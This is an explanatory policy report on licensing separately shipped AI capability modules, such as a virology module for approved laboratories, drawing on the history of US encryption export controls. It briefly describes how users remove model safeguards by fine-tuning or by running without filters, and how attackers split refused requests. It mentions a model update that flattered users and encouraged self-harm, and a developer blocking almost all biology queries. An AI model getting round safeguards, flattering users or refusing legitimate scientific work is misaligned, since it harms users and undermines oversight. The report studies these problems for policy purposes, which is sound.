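# Licensing modular AI components for local deployment under dual-use controls

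## What a separately licensed AI component is, and what it means to bind its use

A separately licensed AI component is a part of an AI system that the developer supplies apart from the rest, under a separate license. Developers usually separate a component because it gives the system an ability that some people need for their work and others could use to do serious harm. The developer can then release the general system to anyone and supply the sensitive component only to customers it has approved. Software companies handled encryption this way from the 1990s, when US export rules restricted strong ciphers, and some scientific and engineering programs are still distributed on similar terms.

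Licensing a component is harder when the approved customer runs it on its own computers. A drug company or a government laboratory may insist on this because its data must not go to anyone else's servers. But a developer that hands over a working copy gives up most of its usual ways of supervising the customer, and it is unclear how much a license can still bind the customer's use.

### The parts of a model

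Today's AI models are neural networks, which are very large webs of simple calculations. A model's *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly each connection counts. Training adjusts them a little at a time as the model gets examples wrong. The first and most expensive stage is pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey on which nominees of more than 30 countries advised. Pre-training produces a *base model*, which has broad knowledge but is not tailored to a particular task. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the finished model is a set of files. Anyone who holds those files can run and alter the model.

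*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on new data. For example, a company could fine-tune a general model on a large collection of X-rays to make it better at reading them. Fine-tuning costs very little compared with pre-training. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger ones. Anyone who has the weights can use fine-tuning to add a capability, remove one, or restore one that the developer had suppressed.

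A developer can change what a model can do without changing the whole model by adding an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, often of a type called LoRA, that works alongside the base model's own weights. Many adapters can share one base model, so a developer can store and ship each one separately. An adapter is therefore one kind of *module*, meaning any part that adds a capability to a host system and that a developer can ship or withhold on its own. Another kind is an extra block of the network that the developer trains together with the base model from the start. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained such blocks for virology and three other specialised fields in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026).

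A *capability profile* is the set of capabilities in a given user's version of a model. The base is always present and each module is either in or out, so four modules allow 16 profiles. A hospital could have one profile and a nuclear laboratory another, following the old computer security principle of least privilege, under which each user gets only the permissions the job requires. Roland and colleagues regard training a separate model for each profile as the gold standard for such access control, but far too expensive for the largest models. Modules are attractive as a cheaper substitute if each capability stays inside its module, which only experiments can settle.

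### Hosted access and local deployment

Most people use AI through *hosted access*, in which the developer runs the model and users send it requests over the internet. Since every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its rules, and patch or withdraw the model, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Developers also cut off individual users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December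 2025 and August 2026, ranging from scams to biological misuse. In some of these cases, Anthropic also passed what it had learned to the authorities.

*Local deployment* means running the model on hardware that the user controls. By default, the developer then does not see the requests, so it cannot refuse them, and it cannot switch the model off. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. People download it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI cannot recall the copies.

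Safeguards released with a model's weights offer limited protection. A filter that screens requests or answers is a separate program, so a user who has the weights can run the model without it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests builds the safeguard into the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them laborious.

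Bengio and colleagues arrange models on a scale from those that nobody outside the company can access to those whose weights, data and code are free to all. Between these extremes, some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them its weights, and others publish the weights with restrictions on use. A module that goes only to approved customers does not fit neatly on this scale, because its weights leave the developer but go to known recipients who have something to lose. Those recipients can still alter and duplicate their copies as easily as they could a public download.

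### Dual-use knowledge: the case of virology

A technology is *dual-use* when it has both civilian and military or harmful applications. Virology is an example, since vaccine makers and makers of biological weapons need much of the same knowledge. A vaccine designer has to know which features of a virus's surface are recognised by human antibodies in order to provoke the right ones, and someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system has to know this too.

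Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the harmfulness of a dual-use question depends on who asks it and why, which the wording does not reveal. A user can give a false explanation, and an attacker can split a request that any safety system would refuse into a series of ordinary-looking ones. Wybitul therefore proposes relying on evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation or a biosafety certificate.

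Developers have run into this difficulty. Volz reports in the New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, September 2026) that scientists had used Anthropic's models for research that could have helped to develop biological weapons. Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate and shut it down. It released its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, and concedes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists.

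The danger this knowledge adds is less certain. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They also describe one recent trial in which people using AI systems without safeguards did substantially better than people with only the internet on tasks that stood in for the steps of acquiring a weapon. Earlier trials found little or no effect, though they used small samples and weaker models. A would-be weapon maker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

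Developers can vet users instead of refusing everyone, and this already happens with hosted models. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, selected institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects after the company has considered their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. OpenAI still blocks anything connected with weapons and continues monitoring. A further tier, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires organisations to give details of themselves and their proposed uses. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biology requests models refuse, recommends opening some content only to verified scientists under institutional oversight, though such vetting is not yet systematic across AI. The burden on ordinary users could be small. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every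 query about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But OpenAI can keep monitoring approved users because it still holds the weights. A laboratory with its own copy would go through the same vetting, but nobody would monitor its use afterwards.

### Two kinds of license

The word "license" has two meanings here. An *export license* is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a person or place, and the state can punish anyone who exports such an item without one. A *software license* is a private agreement in which an owner permits the use of a product on stated terms. If a user breaks those terms, the owner has to find out and go to court. A developer that sends a sensitive module to a foreign laboratory may need both, because a contract with the laboratory does not replace the government's permission, and that permission does not set terms for price, copying or support.

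In the United States the rules on dual-use exports are the *Export Administration Regulations* (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. An exporter's duties depend on facts that BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* puts as simple questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. (A fifth concerns other conduct, such as financing a weapons project.)

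The exporter starts with the Commerce Control List and finds the item's *Export Control Classification Number* (ECCN), a code that identifies which controls apply and why. Code 6A007, which covers gravity meters, carries controls for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The exporter then checks those reasons against the destination in a table called the Country Chart. An X means that the shipment needs a license unless a standing exception applies. Items that fall under the EAR but are not on the list get the catch-all code EAR99 and can usually be shipped without a license. Bans on certain recipients and end uses apply whatever the code, so even an EAR99 item may not go to a blacklisted company.

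With some exceptions, the EAR does not cover publicly available software. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, called a *deemed export*. BIS can also send a single company an *is-informed letter*, which tells it that a particular export now needs a license. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a Commerce Department directive of June 2026 had a similar effect on Anthropic, which responded by switching off two hosted models worldwide.

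### What a licensor may want to bind, and by what means

A licensor that releases a module may care who has it, where it runs, for how long, and for what purpose. Hosting the module would give the licensor some control over each of these, but a local copy gives it none without further measures.

| What the licensor wants to bind | Hosted access | Local copy, by default |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the module | Barring theft, the weights never leave the developer | Staff can copy the files, and the originals stay in place |
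| Where it runs | On machines the developer has chosen | On any machine powerful enough |
| For how long | Until the developer closes the account | For as long as somebody keeps a copy |
| For what purpose | The developer can read the requests, though it may misjudge them | Only the user sees the requests |

Purpose is the hardest of the four to control, even for a hosted model, as Anthropic's trouble with its biologists showed. A developer that hosts its model can control the other three fairly well, but a licensing scheme for local modules has to establish that control in another way.

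The simplest route is to withhold the capability, either by leaving the module out of the version most people get or by keeping the relevant material out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering the training data of protein models selectively removes the targeted ability but may not withstand fine-tuning. Withholding also restricts only people who are not supposed to have the capability, so it doesn't limit how an approved laboratory uses the module.

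A developer can instead lock the capability. Everyone receives the same product, and only approved users hold the *activation key*, a secret that switches on the sensitive part. This makes distribution convenient, but it also puts the locked capability on the disk of every user, including those with the time and skill to attack the lock.

Hardware that enforces the terms is a third possibility. A chip might run the module only on certain machines or only until a certain date. It might also provide *remote attestation*, a signed report that proves to a distant party what hardware and software are running. In principle, such hardware could restore some of the control over place and time that a developer has when it runs the model itself.

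The remaining means is legal penalties under contract, copyright or export law. In theory, these can enforce any of the four aims, including purpose, since a contract can forbid whatever the parties write into it. But they take effect only after a breach, and only against people who are caught and within a court's reach.

The later sections test each way of binding against each of the four aims. They also consider *foreign availability*, the existence of a comparable product beyond the control's reach, because even a perfectly bound module protects little if an equivalent is free to download elsewhere.

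### The running example: a virology module for approved laboratories

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a general model, which anyone may download. It also makes a virology module, which it sends only to laboratories it has approved. They run the module with the general model on their own machines.

Wybitul outlines a similar design for hosted models. The model activates a virology module when a question calls for it, a separate mechanism detects this and looks up the user in the company's database, and the model stops if the user is not authorised. On a laboratory's own computer, this lookup happens only if something enforces it.

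Suppose a vaccine laboratory abroad has passed the developer's checks and signed a software license, and the developer has obtained any export license it needs. Two years later, a researcher leaves for another job with a copy of the module on a drive. The laboratory moves its computing to a cheaper data centre in a third country. Its approval lapses, but the module keeps working. A staff member starts asking how a virus might escape existing antibodies, which could be a sensible question about next year's vaccine. Meanwhile, someone who never applied for access downloads the general model and starts fine-tuning it on published virology papers.

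## The crypto wars: how controls on exporting encryption rose and fell

The US government has tried before to license software that outsiders could write from published work. Until 2000 it restricted exports of strong *encryption*, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks and online shops needed encryption to protect their customers, but foreign armies and criminals could use the same programs to hide their messages from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The dispute over these rules, known as the crypto wars, ran through the 1990s and ended when the government gave up most of the controls.

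### Encryption on the munitions list

During the Cold War, the US State Department licensed munitions exports and the Commerce Department handled dual-use goods, as Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). Almost everyone who bought encryption equipment bought it for a government or an army, so officials put all encryption on the US Munitions List, whatever its purpose. A munitions license covered one product and one named customer. The State Department could refuse it even if the customer could easily get the same thing elsewhere, whereas Commerce weighed foreign availability against the military risk.

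Export controls on encryption caused little trouble while civilians had no use for it. Until the 1970s the NSA largely controlled encryption policy, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had developed, to protect its sensitive but unclassified data. Around the same time academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly over an open line. Papers and books followed. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publishing such research, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency for its opinion.

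The government could not stop people publishing, but it could still stop companies exporting. Diffie and Landau argue that this restrained encryption inside the United States as well. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Security is hard to add to a finished product, so it had to be part of the design from the start, and a company that made a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else paid for both and showed its foreign customers that they were getting second best. Many companies found it easier to sell weak products everywhere. (Both writers worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with customers abroad, so they were not neutral.)

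Licenses were also poorly suited to mass-market software. Approval could take weeks or months, longer than many firms allowed for buying a whole computer system. The exporter had to name the final customer, which a company that sold through resellers often couldn't do.

### The 40-bit limit

A cipher's key is a secret number, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two RSA ciphers would get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could find the right one in a month or so.

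Four years later it was far easier. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, worked out what it would cost to break a key simply by trying the possibilities. On average an attacker has to test half of them. A programmable chip on a $400 card could test 30 million keys a second, so it would take about five hours. If its owner kept it running for three years, each key would cost eight cents. The same calculation for the 56-bit keys of DES, which the government allowed abroad only for certain uses such as bank transfers, gave an attacker more trouble, though a rich one could still manage it:

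| Attacker's spending | Equipment | Time to find a 40-bit key | Time to find a 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | A year and a half |
| $300,000 | Programmable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 | Custom-made chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom-made chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits for current use and 90 bits for anything that had to stay secret for 20 years. They noted that strong encryption takes hardly more computing than weak encryption, so the limit saved users almost no computing. The Business Software Alliance, an industry body, had hired them, according to the IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996). Software companies wanted the limit raised, but the arithmetic is simple enough for anyone to check. Two French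 graduate students had also already broken one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in a few days on their school's idle computers.

Forty-bit keys did not suit the NSA either. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and Diffie and Landau point out that even weak encryption would make that selection very hard if enough people used it.

Netscape, whose web browser was then the most popular, produced two editions of it. The American one used 128-bit keys. The international one also generated 128-bit keys but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, which left 40 secret. The American edition took extra effort to get, so most Americans also ended up with the weaker international one.

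### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread over the internet. Its keys were far longer than the export rules permitted. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year before the government dropped the case without giving a reason.

Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the decision not to prosecute Zimmermann. MIT Press had published PGP's *source code*, the text of the program as a programmer writes it, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, so anyone who bought the book could scan it and recreate the working program. The government did not challenge the book, presumably because it expected to lose a case about press freedom. But prosecutors may instead have dropped the case because they doubted they could prove that Zimmermann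 had exported anything himself.

The book showed how to get a later version abroad legally. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of printed source code for PGP 5.0 and built an international edition from them. The regulations of the time covered source code on a floppy disk but exempted the same code on paper, though officials reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan.

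### Spare keys for the government

In 1993 the government tried another approach, *key escrow*, which would let people use strong encryption as long as the government could obtain the keys. The NSA designed the Clipper chip for key escrow in telephones. Its cipher had an 80-bit key and was much stronger than DES. Each chip had its own built-in key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. With every call, the chip sent a data field from which an agent with both halves could recover the key for that conversation.

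The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard, but hardly anyone bought the chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze found that a user could send a bogus data field that the receiving chip would still accept, and so use the strong cipher without giving the government access.

After studying encryption policy for Congress for two years, the National Research Council advised against pushing escrow aggressively. Tech Monitor reported in 1996 that the council had also advised the government to make 56-bit DES easy to export and to raise the limit as computers improved. The council's 16-member committee warned that tight controls would leave a gap in the market for foreign companies.

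By then officials were using export licenses as a bargaining tool. In November 1996 President Clinton ordered that control of non-military encryption exports move from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which issued its new rules in December. A company could export 56-bit products if it promised to add *key recovery* within two years. Under key recovery, a third party would hold a spare key that investigators could obtain by legal process. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that financial institutions also got easier terms.

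The transfer to the Commerce Department changed less than it seemed to. Commerce took on State Department staff along with the licensing work, and the Justice Department, which cared most about wiretaps, gained a say in licensing. Encryption also remained a special case under the EAR, where the exceptions for other software did not apply to it. Posting encryption software on the internet counted as exporting it unless the owner took steps to keep foreigners out.

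Few foreign customers had reason to want a product if an American court could demand a spare key to it. In September 1998 the administration dropped the requirement for key recovery plans and eased the export of 56-bit products generally, according to the White House fact sheet *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998). It also let companies export encryption of any strength to certain users, including foreign subsidiaries of American firms. The government had given up on getting the keys, but it still had to decide how strong the encryption sold to ordinary foreign customers could be.

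### Bernstein and Junger: is source code speech?

Two academics, meanwhile, had challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as a paper, as two C programs, and as instructions in English. The State Department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license for all three. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that the rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A district judge in California agreed that source code is speech and ruled for him under the old State Department rules in 1996 and again under the new Commerce Department rules in 1997.

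The government appealed, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The government's main argument was that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can make a machine do something without informing anyone. Judge Betty Fletcher rejected this for the majority. A computer can't run source code until another program has translated it into *object code*, the string of digits that the machine executes, and cryptographers read one another's source code much as mathematicians read equations. In Fletcher's view, speech keeps its protection even when it is also functional.

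Fletcher held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide, but the deadline no longer applied if they referred an application to the president, and nobody could appeal to a court. There was evidence that cryptographers had begun to censor themselves for fear of how officials would treat their later applications.

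The holding was narrow. Fletcher wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she did not rule out all government control of encryption. Judge Myron Bright, who cast the second vote, agreed with the dissenting judge that source code also controls computers, and thought the Supreme Court should perhaps take the case.

On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion, so no court has to follow it. The government then loosened its export rules, and in April 2000 the judges sent the case back without deciding it. Bernstein complained that the new rules were still too burdensome, but he lost in 2003 because he had no standing to sue, according to the case history *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* in the Clearinghouse, a database of American lawsuits.

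The other plaintiff was Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 Commerce told him that four of his five programs needed a license. It also said he could export the printed first chapter of his textbook, which contained encryption code, without a license, but would need one for an electronic copy if it included controlled software.

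A district judge ruled against Junger, finding source code too functional to count as protected speech. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects code. It added that the code's function matters when a court decides how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. It did not decide whether national security did so in this case, and returned the case to the lower court because Commerce had just changed its rules.

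The two lawsuits left one precedent: federal courts in four states must treat source code as protected speech. Neither produced a lasting decision on whether the government may require a license to export source code. Later arguments about publishing model weights start from these outcomes.

### The retreat of 1999 and 2000

On 16 September 1999, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion, the administration announced that it would lift most of the controls. Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration, the forerunner of BIS, published the details in *Revisions to Encryption Items* on 14 January 2000. The new rule let companies send encryption of any key length to private individuals and businesses in every country except seven that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Companies first had to submit the product for a technical review, but could ship after 30 days if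 they heard nothing. Widely sold retail products could also go to foreign governments, but other sales to governments still needed a license.

People who published source code for free got the simplest terms. They had to email the bureau the web address, or a copy of the code, by the time they posted it. The bureau also said that posting code where anyone could download it would not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden country.

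In October 2000, the bureau's second set of *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) removed the 30-day wait and the distinction between private and government buyers for the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan, Australia and Switzerland. According to Microsoft, Windows 2000 was the first platform to ship internationally under the new policy. Some obligations remain in force today, as the next section explains.

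### Why the government gave way

At the announcement, recorded in the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre rejected a news report that the White House had sacrificed security to please the technology industry. He said the Pentagon had written the first draft of the policy because it was the largest single organisation operating in cyberspace and needed strong encryption as much as anybody. He also argued that the old rules, which varied by country, industry and key length, were so complex that they led to mistakes. The government would still get what it most needed, a review of each product before export and reports on where some products went afterwards.

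Commerce Secretary William Daley gave a more commercial reason, the promise of online trade. Attorney General Janet Reno conceded that more terrorists and criminals would now use encryption, and asked Congress for money for an FBI centre that would help police read encrypted evidence. Yet as recently as July, she had been warning Congress about the threat from encryption, as McCullagh noted in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* (1999), an article for Wired. Hamre's account explains why the Pentagon could accept the new policy, but is less convincing on why the policy changed in 1999, since the old rules had been complicated for years.

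The lawsuits were probably not the main reason the controls were relaxed, though free-speech campaigners often credit them. The government had already relaxed the rules in 1992, 1996 and 1998, before any appeals court had ruled. In September 1999 it was still fighting the Bernstein decision, and none of the officials mentioned the case in their prepared remarks. But the lawsuits probably explain why Commerce treated source code so generously. While both appeals were pending, it allowed the export of almost exactly what Bernstein and Junger had wanted to post, which spared it the risk of a final defeat.

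Pressure from industry is easier to trace. American companies made over 70 percent of the world's software, and exports brought in half the revenue of many of them, according to an industry witness's *Prepared Statement* to Congress. Two bills to remove the controls were before Congress, and Hamre said the Pentagon would ask the president to veto one of them, the SAFE Act. An administration worried about losing control of the issue had good reason to offer a milder relaxation of the controls first. When a reporter asked whether corporate pressure had led to the change, Hamre said no, but Steinberg had just described working closely with two industry groups on the policy.

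Foreign competition and internet commerce strengthened the industry's complaints. The Los Angeles Times' *Government Is Dealt Blow on Encryption Code Restraints* reported the companies' argument that the rules shut them out of a growing market while criminals could use foreign programs. The clearest official evidence is from October 2000, when the bureau explained that it was acting alongside the European Union's decision to ease its own exports, so that American companies would not be at a disadvantage. The most likely explanation is that selling secure products abroad had become too valuable, and foreign substitutes too easy to get, for the government to keep restricting its own companies.

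### What the controls achieved

The controls worked to some extent. In the late 1990s, Microsoft's developer documentation described export restrictions as "a very effective deterrent" to strong encryption in mass-market software, both at home and abroad, because closing almost all foreign markets to strong products had removed much of the reason to build them. Microsoft itself separated encryption into signed add-on modules to keep Windows exportable. The company disliked the rules and had a motive to exaggerate the damage, but Diffie and Landau, writing in 2000, also thought that encryption protected only a tiny share of the world's communications. They attributed this to technical difficulty and weak demand as well as politics.

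The Department of Commerce still argued in a 2001 report that encryption controls could be very effective, because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption and most of the countries able to make it were friendly to the United States. Commerce was defending its own program, but its argument about supply had merit, because a control works best while there are few suppliers and all of them have to obey it.

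How far this success carries over to AI depends on whom a control is meant to stop. The NSA benefited when millions of ordinary people used the weak encryption that came with their browsers, even though anyone determined enough could get PGP. A developer who restricts a virology module is worried about the few people who are that determined. Export controls on encryption did little to hinder such people, so a control on a dangerous AI capability would have to work much better against them.

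### Leftover weak ciphers: FREAK and Logjam

The controls kept causing harm after the government lifted them. In the 1990s the designers of SSL, the protocol that secures web connections, included deliberately weak "export" options so that American servers could connect with foreign browsers. Some of these options used 512-bit public keys, which are weak because public keys must be much longer than ordinary cipher keys to be equally strong. Nobody needed the export options after 2000, but many servers kept supporting them, and so did SSL's successor, TLS.

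In March 2015 researchers at the French institute INRIA and Microsoft Research disclosed an attack called FREAK. The attacker sits between a browser and a website, on a shared wireless network for example, and alters the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit key. A browser should reject a weak key it didn't request, but bugs in the software that Apple, Google and Microsoft used made their browsers accept it. The attacker could then break the key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept using the same weak key for days or longer, so breaking it once let the attacker read or alter many people's connections.

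The websites vulnerable to FREAK included the NSA's own. Two months later, an overlapping team disclosed Logjam, which exploited the export version of Diffie-Hellman, another method for agreeing on keys. This time the flaw was in the TLS protocol, so even a browser without bugs was at risk. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After about a week of computing on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in roughly a minute. Browser makers responded to the two attacks by fixing the bugs and refusing such short keys.

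## How encryption was made into separately licensed modules

While export controls on encryption were still strict, software companies moved the encryption into separate plug-in modules so that only the modules needed export approval and the main program could be exported almost anywhere. Network equipment makers later shipped products with the encryption built in but disabled until the customer got an activation key. US export rules still recognise both designs. A developer that publishes a general AI model and restricts its virology module would be dividing its product in much the same way.

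### Microsoft's socket

In the late 1990s, a Windows program that needed encryption could call CryptoAPI, a set of standard functions in the operating system. CryptoAPI passed the request to a *cryptographic service provider* (CSP), a separate module that contained the ciphers. Microsoft supplied a basic provider with Windows, and other companies could write their own. A bank that wanted different ciphers could install another provider and keep its existing programs.

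The simplest design would have let anyone's module plug in, but Microsoft told developers that it could not allow this because US export law treated software with an interface for cryptographic services as a highly restricted item. An open CryptoAPI would have made Windows ineligible for export from the United States or Canada. Without this restriction, a company could have exported a product with the interface but no module, and a foreign customer could have added a strong module from a local supplier, ending up with the product that the rules were supposed to stop.

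Microsoft therefore made Windows load only modules that carried Microsoft's digital signature. The vendor of a new module computed its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and Microsoft signed the hash with a secret key. When a program asked for the module, Windows computed the hash again and checked the signature with the matching public key, which was built into Windows.

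With this check in place, Microsoft could export Windows NT and Windows 95 to all but embargoed countries and banned customers. The controls on strong encryption now applied to the module's maker. Microsoft pointed out that this added no burden, since a company selling an encryption module had to obey the export rules whether or not the module worked with Windows.

### What the module's vendor certified

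American and Canadian vendors had to complete Microsoft's *Export Compliance Certificate* for each module they wanted signed. In it, they described the module's cryptographic functions, gave the address where they developed it, and declared whether they would distribute it only in North America or also abroad.

A vendor that chose North America as its market certified that it did not intend to export the module and promised to get US approval if its plans changed. Microsoft would sign a module for sale abroad only if the vendor showed that it already had export approval for that product name and version.

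Microsoft promised to sign its competitors' modules too. It ordinarily needed only a module's hash, not the module itself, so its signature showed that the vendor had completed the paperwork, not that Microsoft had examined the ciphers. The certificate made the vendor wholly responsible for where the module went and how people might use it, including any diversion abroad. A module certified for North America would presumably have loaded on a computer in another country, since the certificate mentions no technical limit on location.

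The signature requirement also gave the United States some influence over foreign software. John Gilmore (1999), a programmer who campaigned against the encryption controls, wrote on the Bugtraq security mailing list that Microsoft's export deal stopped it from signing strong encryption code from outside the United States. A European company could write a strong cipher without American permission, but it could not plug it into CryptoAPI without Microsoft's signature.

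### Java's signed providers and policy files

The Java programming platform has a similar socket for encryption modules, called the Java Cryptography Extension (JCE). IBM's *Application Exportability* explains that only people in the United States and Canada could use the JCE before version 1.2.1, because it lacked the mechanism that export rules required to keep out unapproved modules. Version 1.2.1 accepted only modules signed by a trusted entity, which made it exportable.

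Oracle vets the vendors of Java encryption modules, whereas Microsoft signed each module. Oracle's *Obtain a JCE Code Signing Certificate* requires a company to submit its contact details, a description of its business and its reason for applying. Oracle runs a background check and, if the company passes, issues a certificate that lets it sign modules for five years. The company must also complete Oracle's *Certification Form for CSPs*, in which it promises to obey the EAR and accepts responsibility for getting export approval.

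Java had a second control that limited the strength of the encryption no matter which module supplied it. *Jurisdiction policy files* on the user's computer set the longest key that a program could use. When a program set up a cipher, the JCE checked the key against this limit and rejected it if it was too long. According to IBM's *Appendix B*, users in the United States and Canada could download files with no limit, while the files for everyone else capped RSA, a public-key cipher, at 512 bits. An application that needed stronger encryption could carry its own signed permission file. The same Java software and module could therefore allow stronger encryption for one user than for another.

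The limits began as an export control but lasted well beyond the American relaxation of 2000. By then the stated reason for them was that some countries restricted imports of strong encryption. Users in most countries could download an "unlimited strength" set of files and copy it over the limited one. OpenJDK's *Release Note* records that Java later shipped with both sets and used the unlimited one by default. OpenJDK's release notes for Java 9 add that users can now edit the files themselves.

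Provider signing has also continued since the strict controls ended. In July 2025, a Java developer proposed that the platform stop trusting certificates from Sun's old signing authority. *Remove Sun Microsystems JCE Code Signing Root CA* (Wetmore, 2025) explained that this meant signing some existing files again. Oracle still issues new certificates, though some builds of OpenJDK, the open-source edition of Java, do not require one.

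### Open cryptographic interfaces

*Part 772*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of EAR definitions, defines an *open cryptographic interface* as a mechanism designed to let a customer insert cryptography "without the intervention, help or assistance of the manufacturer". One of its examples of such intervention is the manufacturer signing cryptographic code, as Microsoft did.

The definition excludes interfaces that offer a fixed set of algorithms and key lengths. It also excludes general programming interfaces that accept any kind of add-on and contain no cryptography of their own. Without this second exclusion, almost any program that accepts plug-ins might count as an encryption product.

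The Commerce Department's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) confirms that an open interface is what the trade calls "crypto-with-a-hole". A product whose interface isn't fixed counts as closed only if something, such as digital signatures, binds the cryptography to the product. Otherwise it provides an "open door" to unauthenticated encryption. Reviewers could examine every cipher in an open product and still not know what encryption a customer would run on it.

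The rules have since become looser, but products with an open interface still face one of the tighter restrictions. Companies now export most encryption under License Exception ENC, which saves them from applying for a license for each sale. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, the exception covers a product with an open interface only if the customer is located or headquartered in one of a group of favoured countries. In October 2000 these were the members of the European Union and eight others. A company can send an ordinary finished product with strong encryption to a private customer almost anywhere, but may need an individual license if the product has an open interface.

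The definition depends on what the manufacturer designed the interface to allow, so an interface with a signature check is closed even if a skilled user could disable the check. The rule for dormant encryption is stricter on this point because it requires the lock to be secure.

### Dormant encryption and activation keys

A manufacturer may prefer to build one router model for the whole world, with strong encryption in every unit, and sell an activation key to customers who are allowed to use the encryption. The Commerce Department stated in answers from 2000 that dormant encryption, and whatever the manufacturer used to enable it, came under the same controls as active encryption.

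The present rule is more generous and rests on the term *cryptographic activation*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation* defines this as a technique that "specifically activates or enables cryptographic capability of an item" through a mechanism the manufacturer provides. The mechanism must be uniquely bound to a single copy of the item or to one customer, who may have many copies. It could be a license key based on a serial number, for example, or a digitally signed certificate.

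Suppose a manufacturer ships a router whose encryption does not work until someone installs an activation key. Until then, the router does not fall under 5A002.a, the main control list entry for encryption equipment, although other entries may apply. When the customer asks for a key, the manufacturer checks whether it may supply one. The key has its own entries on the control list, so the manufacturer cannot avoid the encryption rules by sending it separately. If the key is for high-capacity equipment that the rules call network infrastructure, the key counts as network infrastructure too.

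Once the customer installs the key, the router becomes a controlled encryption product. Reselling it to a buyer in another country is then a *reexport*, which needs its own authorisation under the EAR. The manufacturer has delayed the control until it knows who the customer is, which helps a company that ships through warehouses and resellers.

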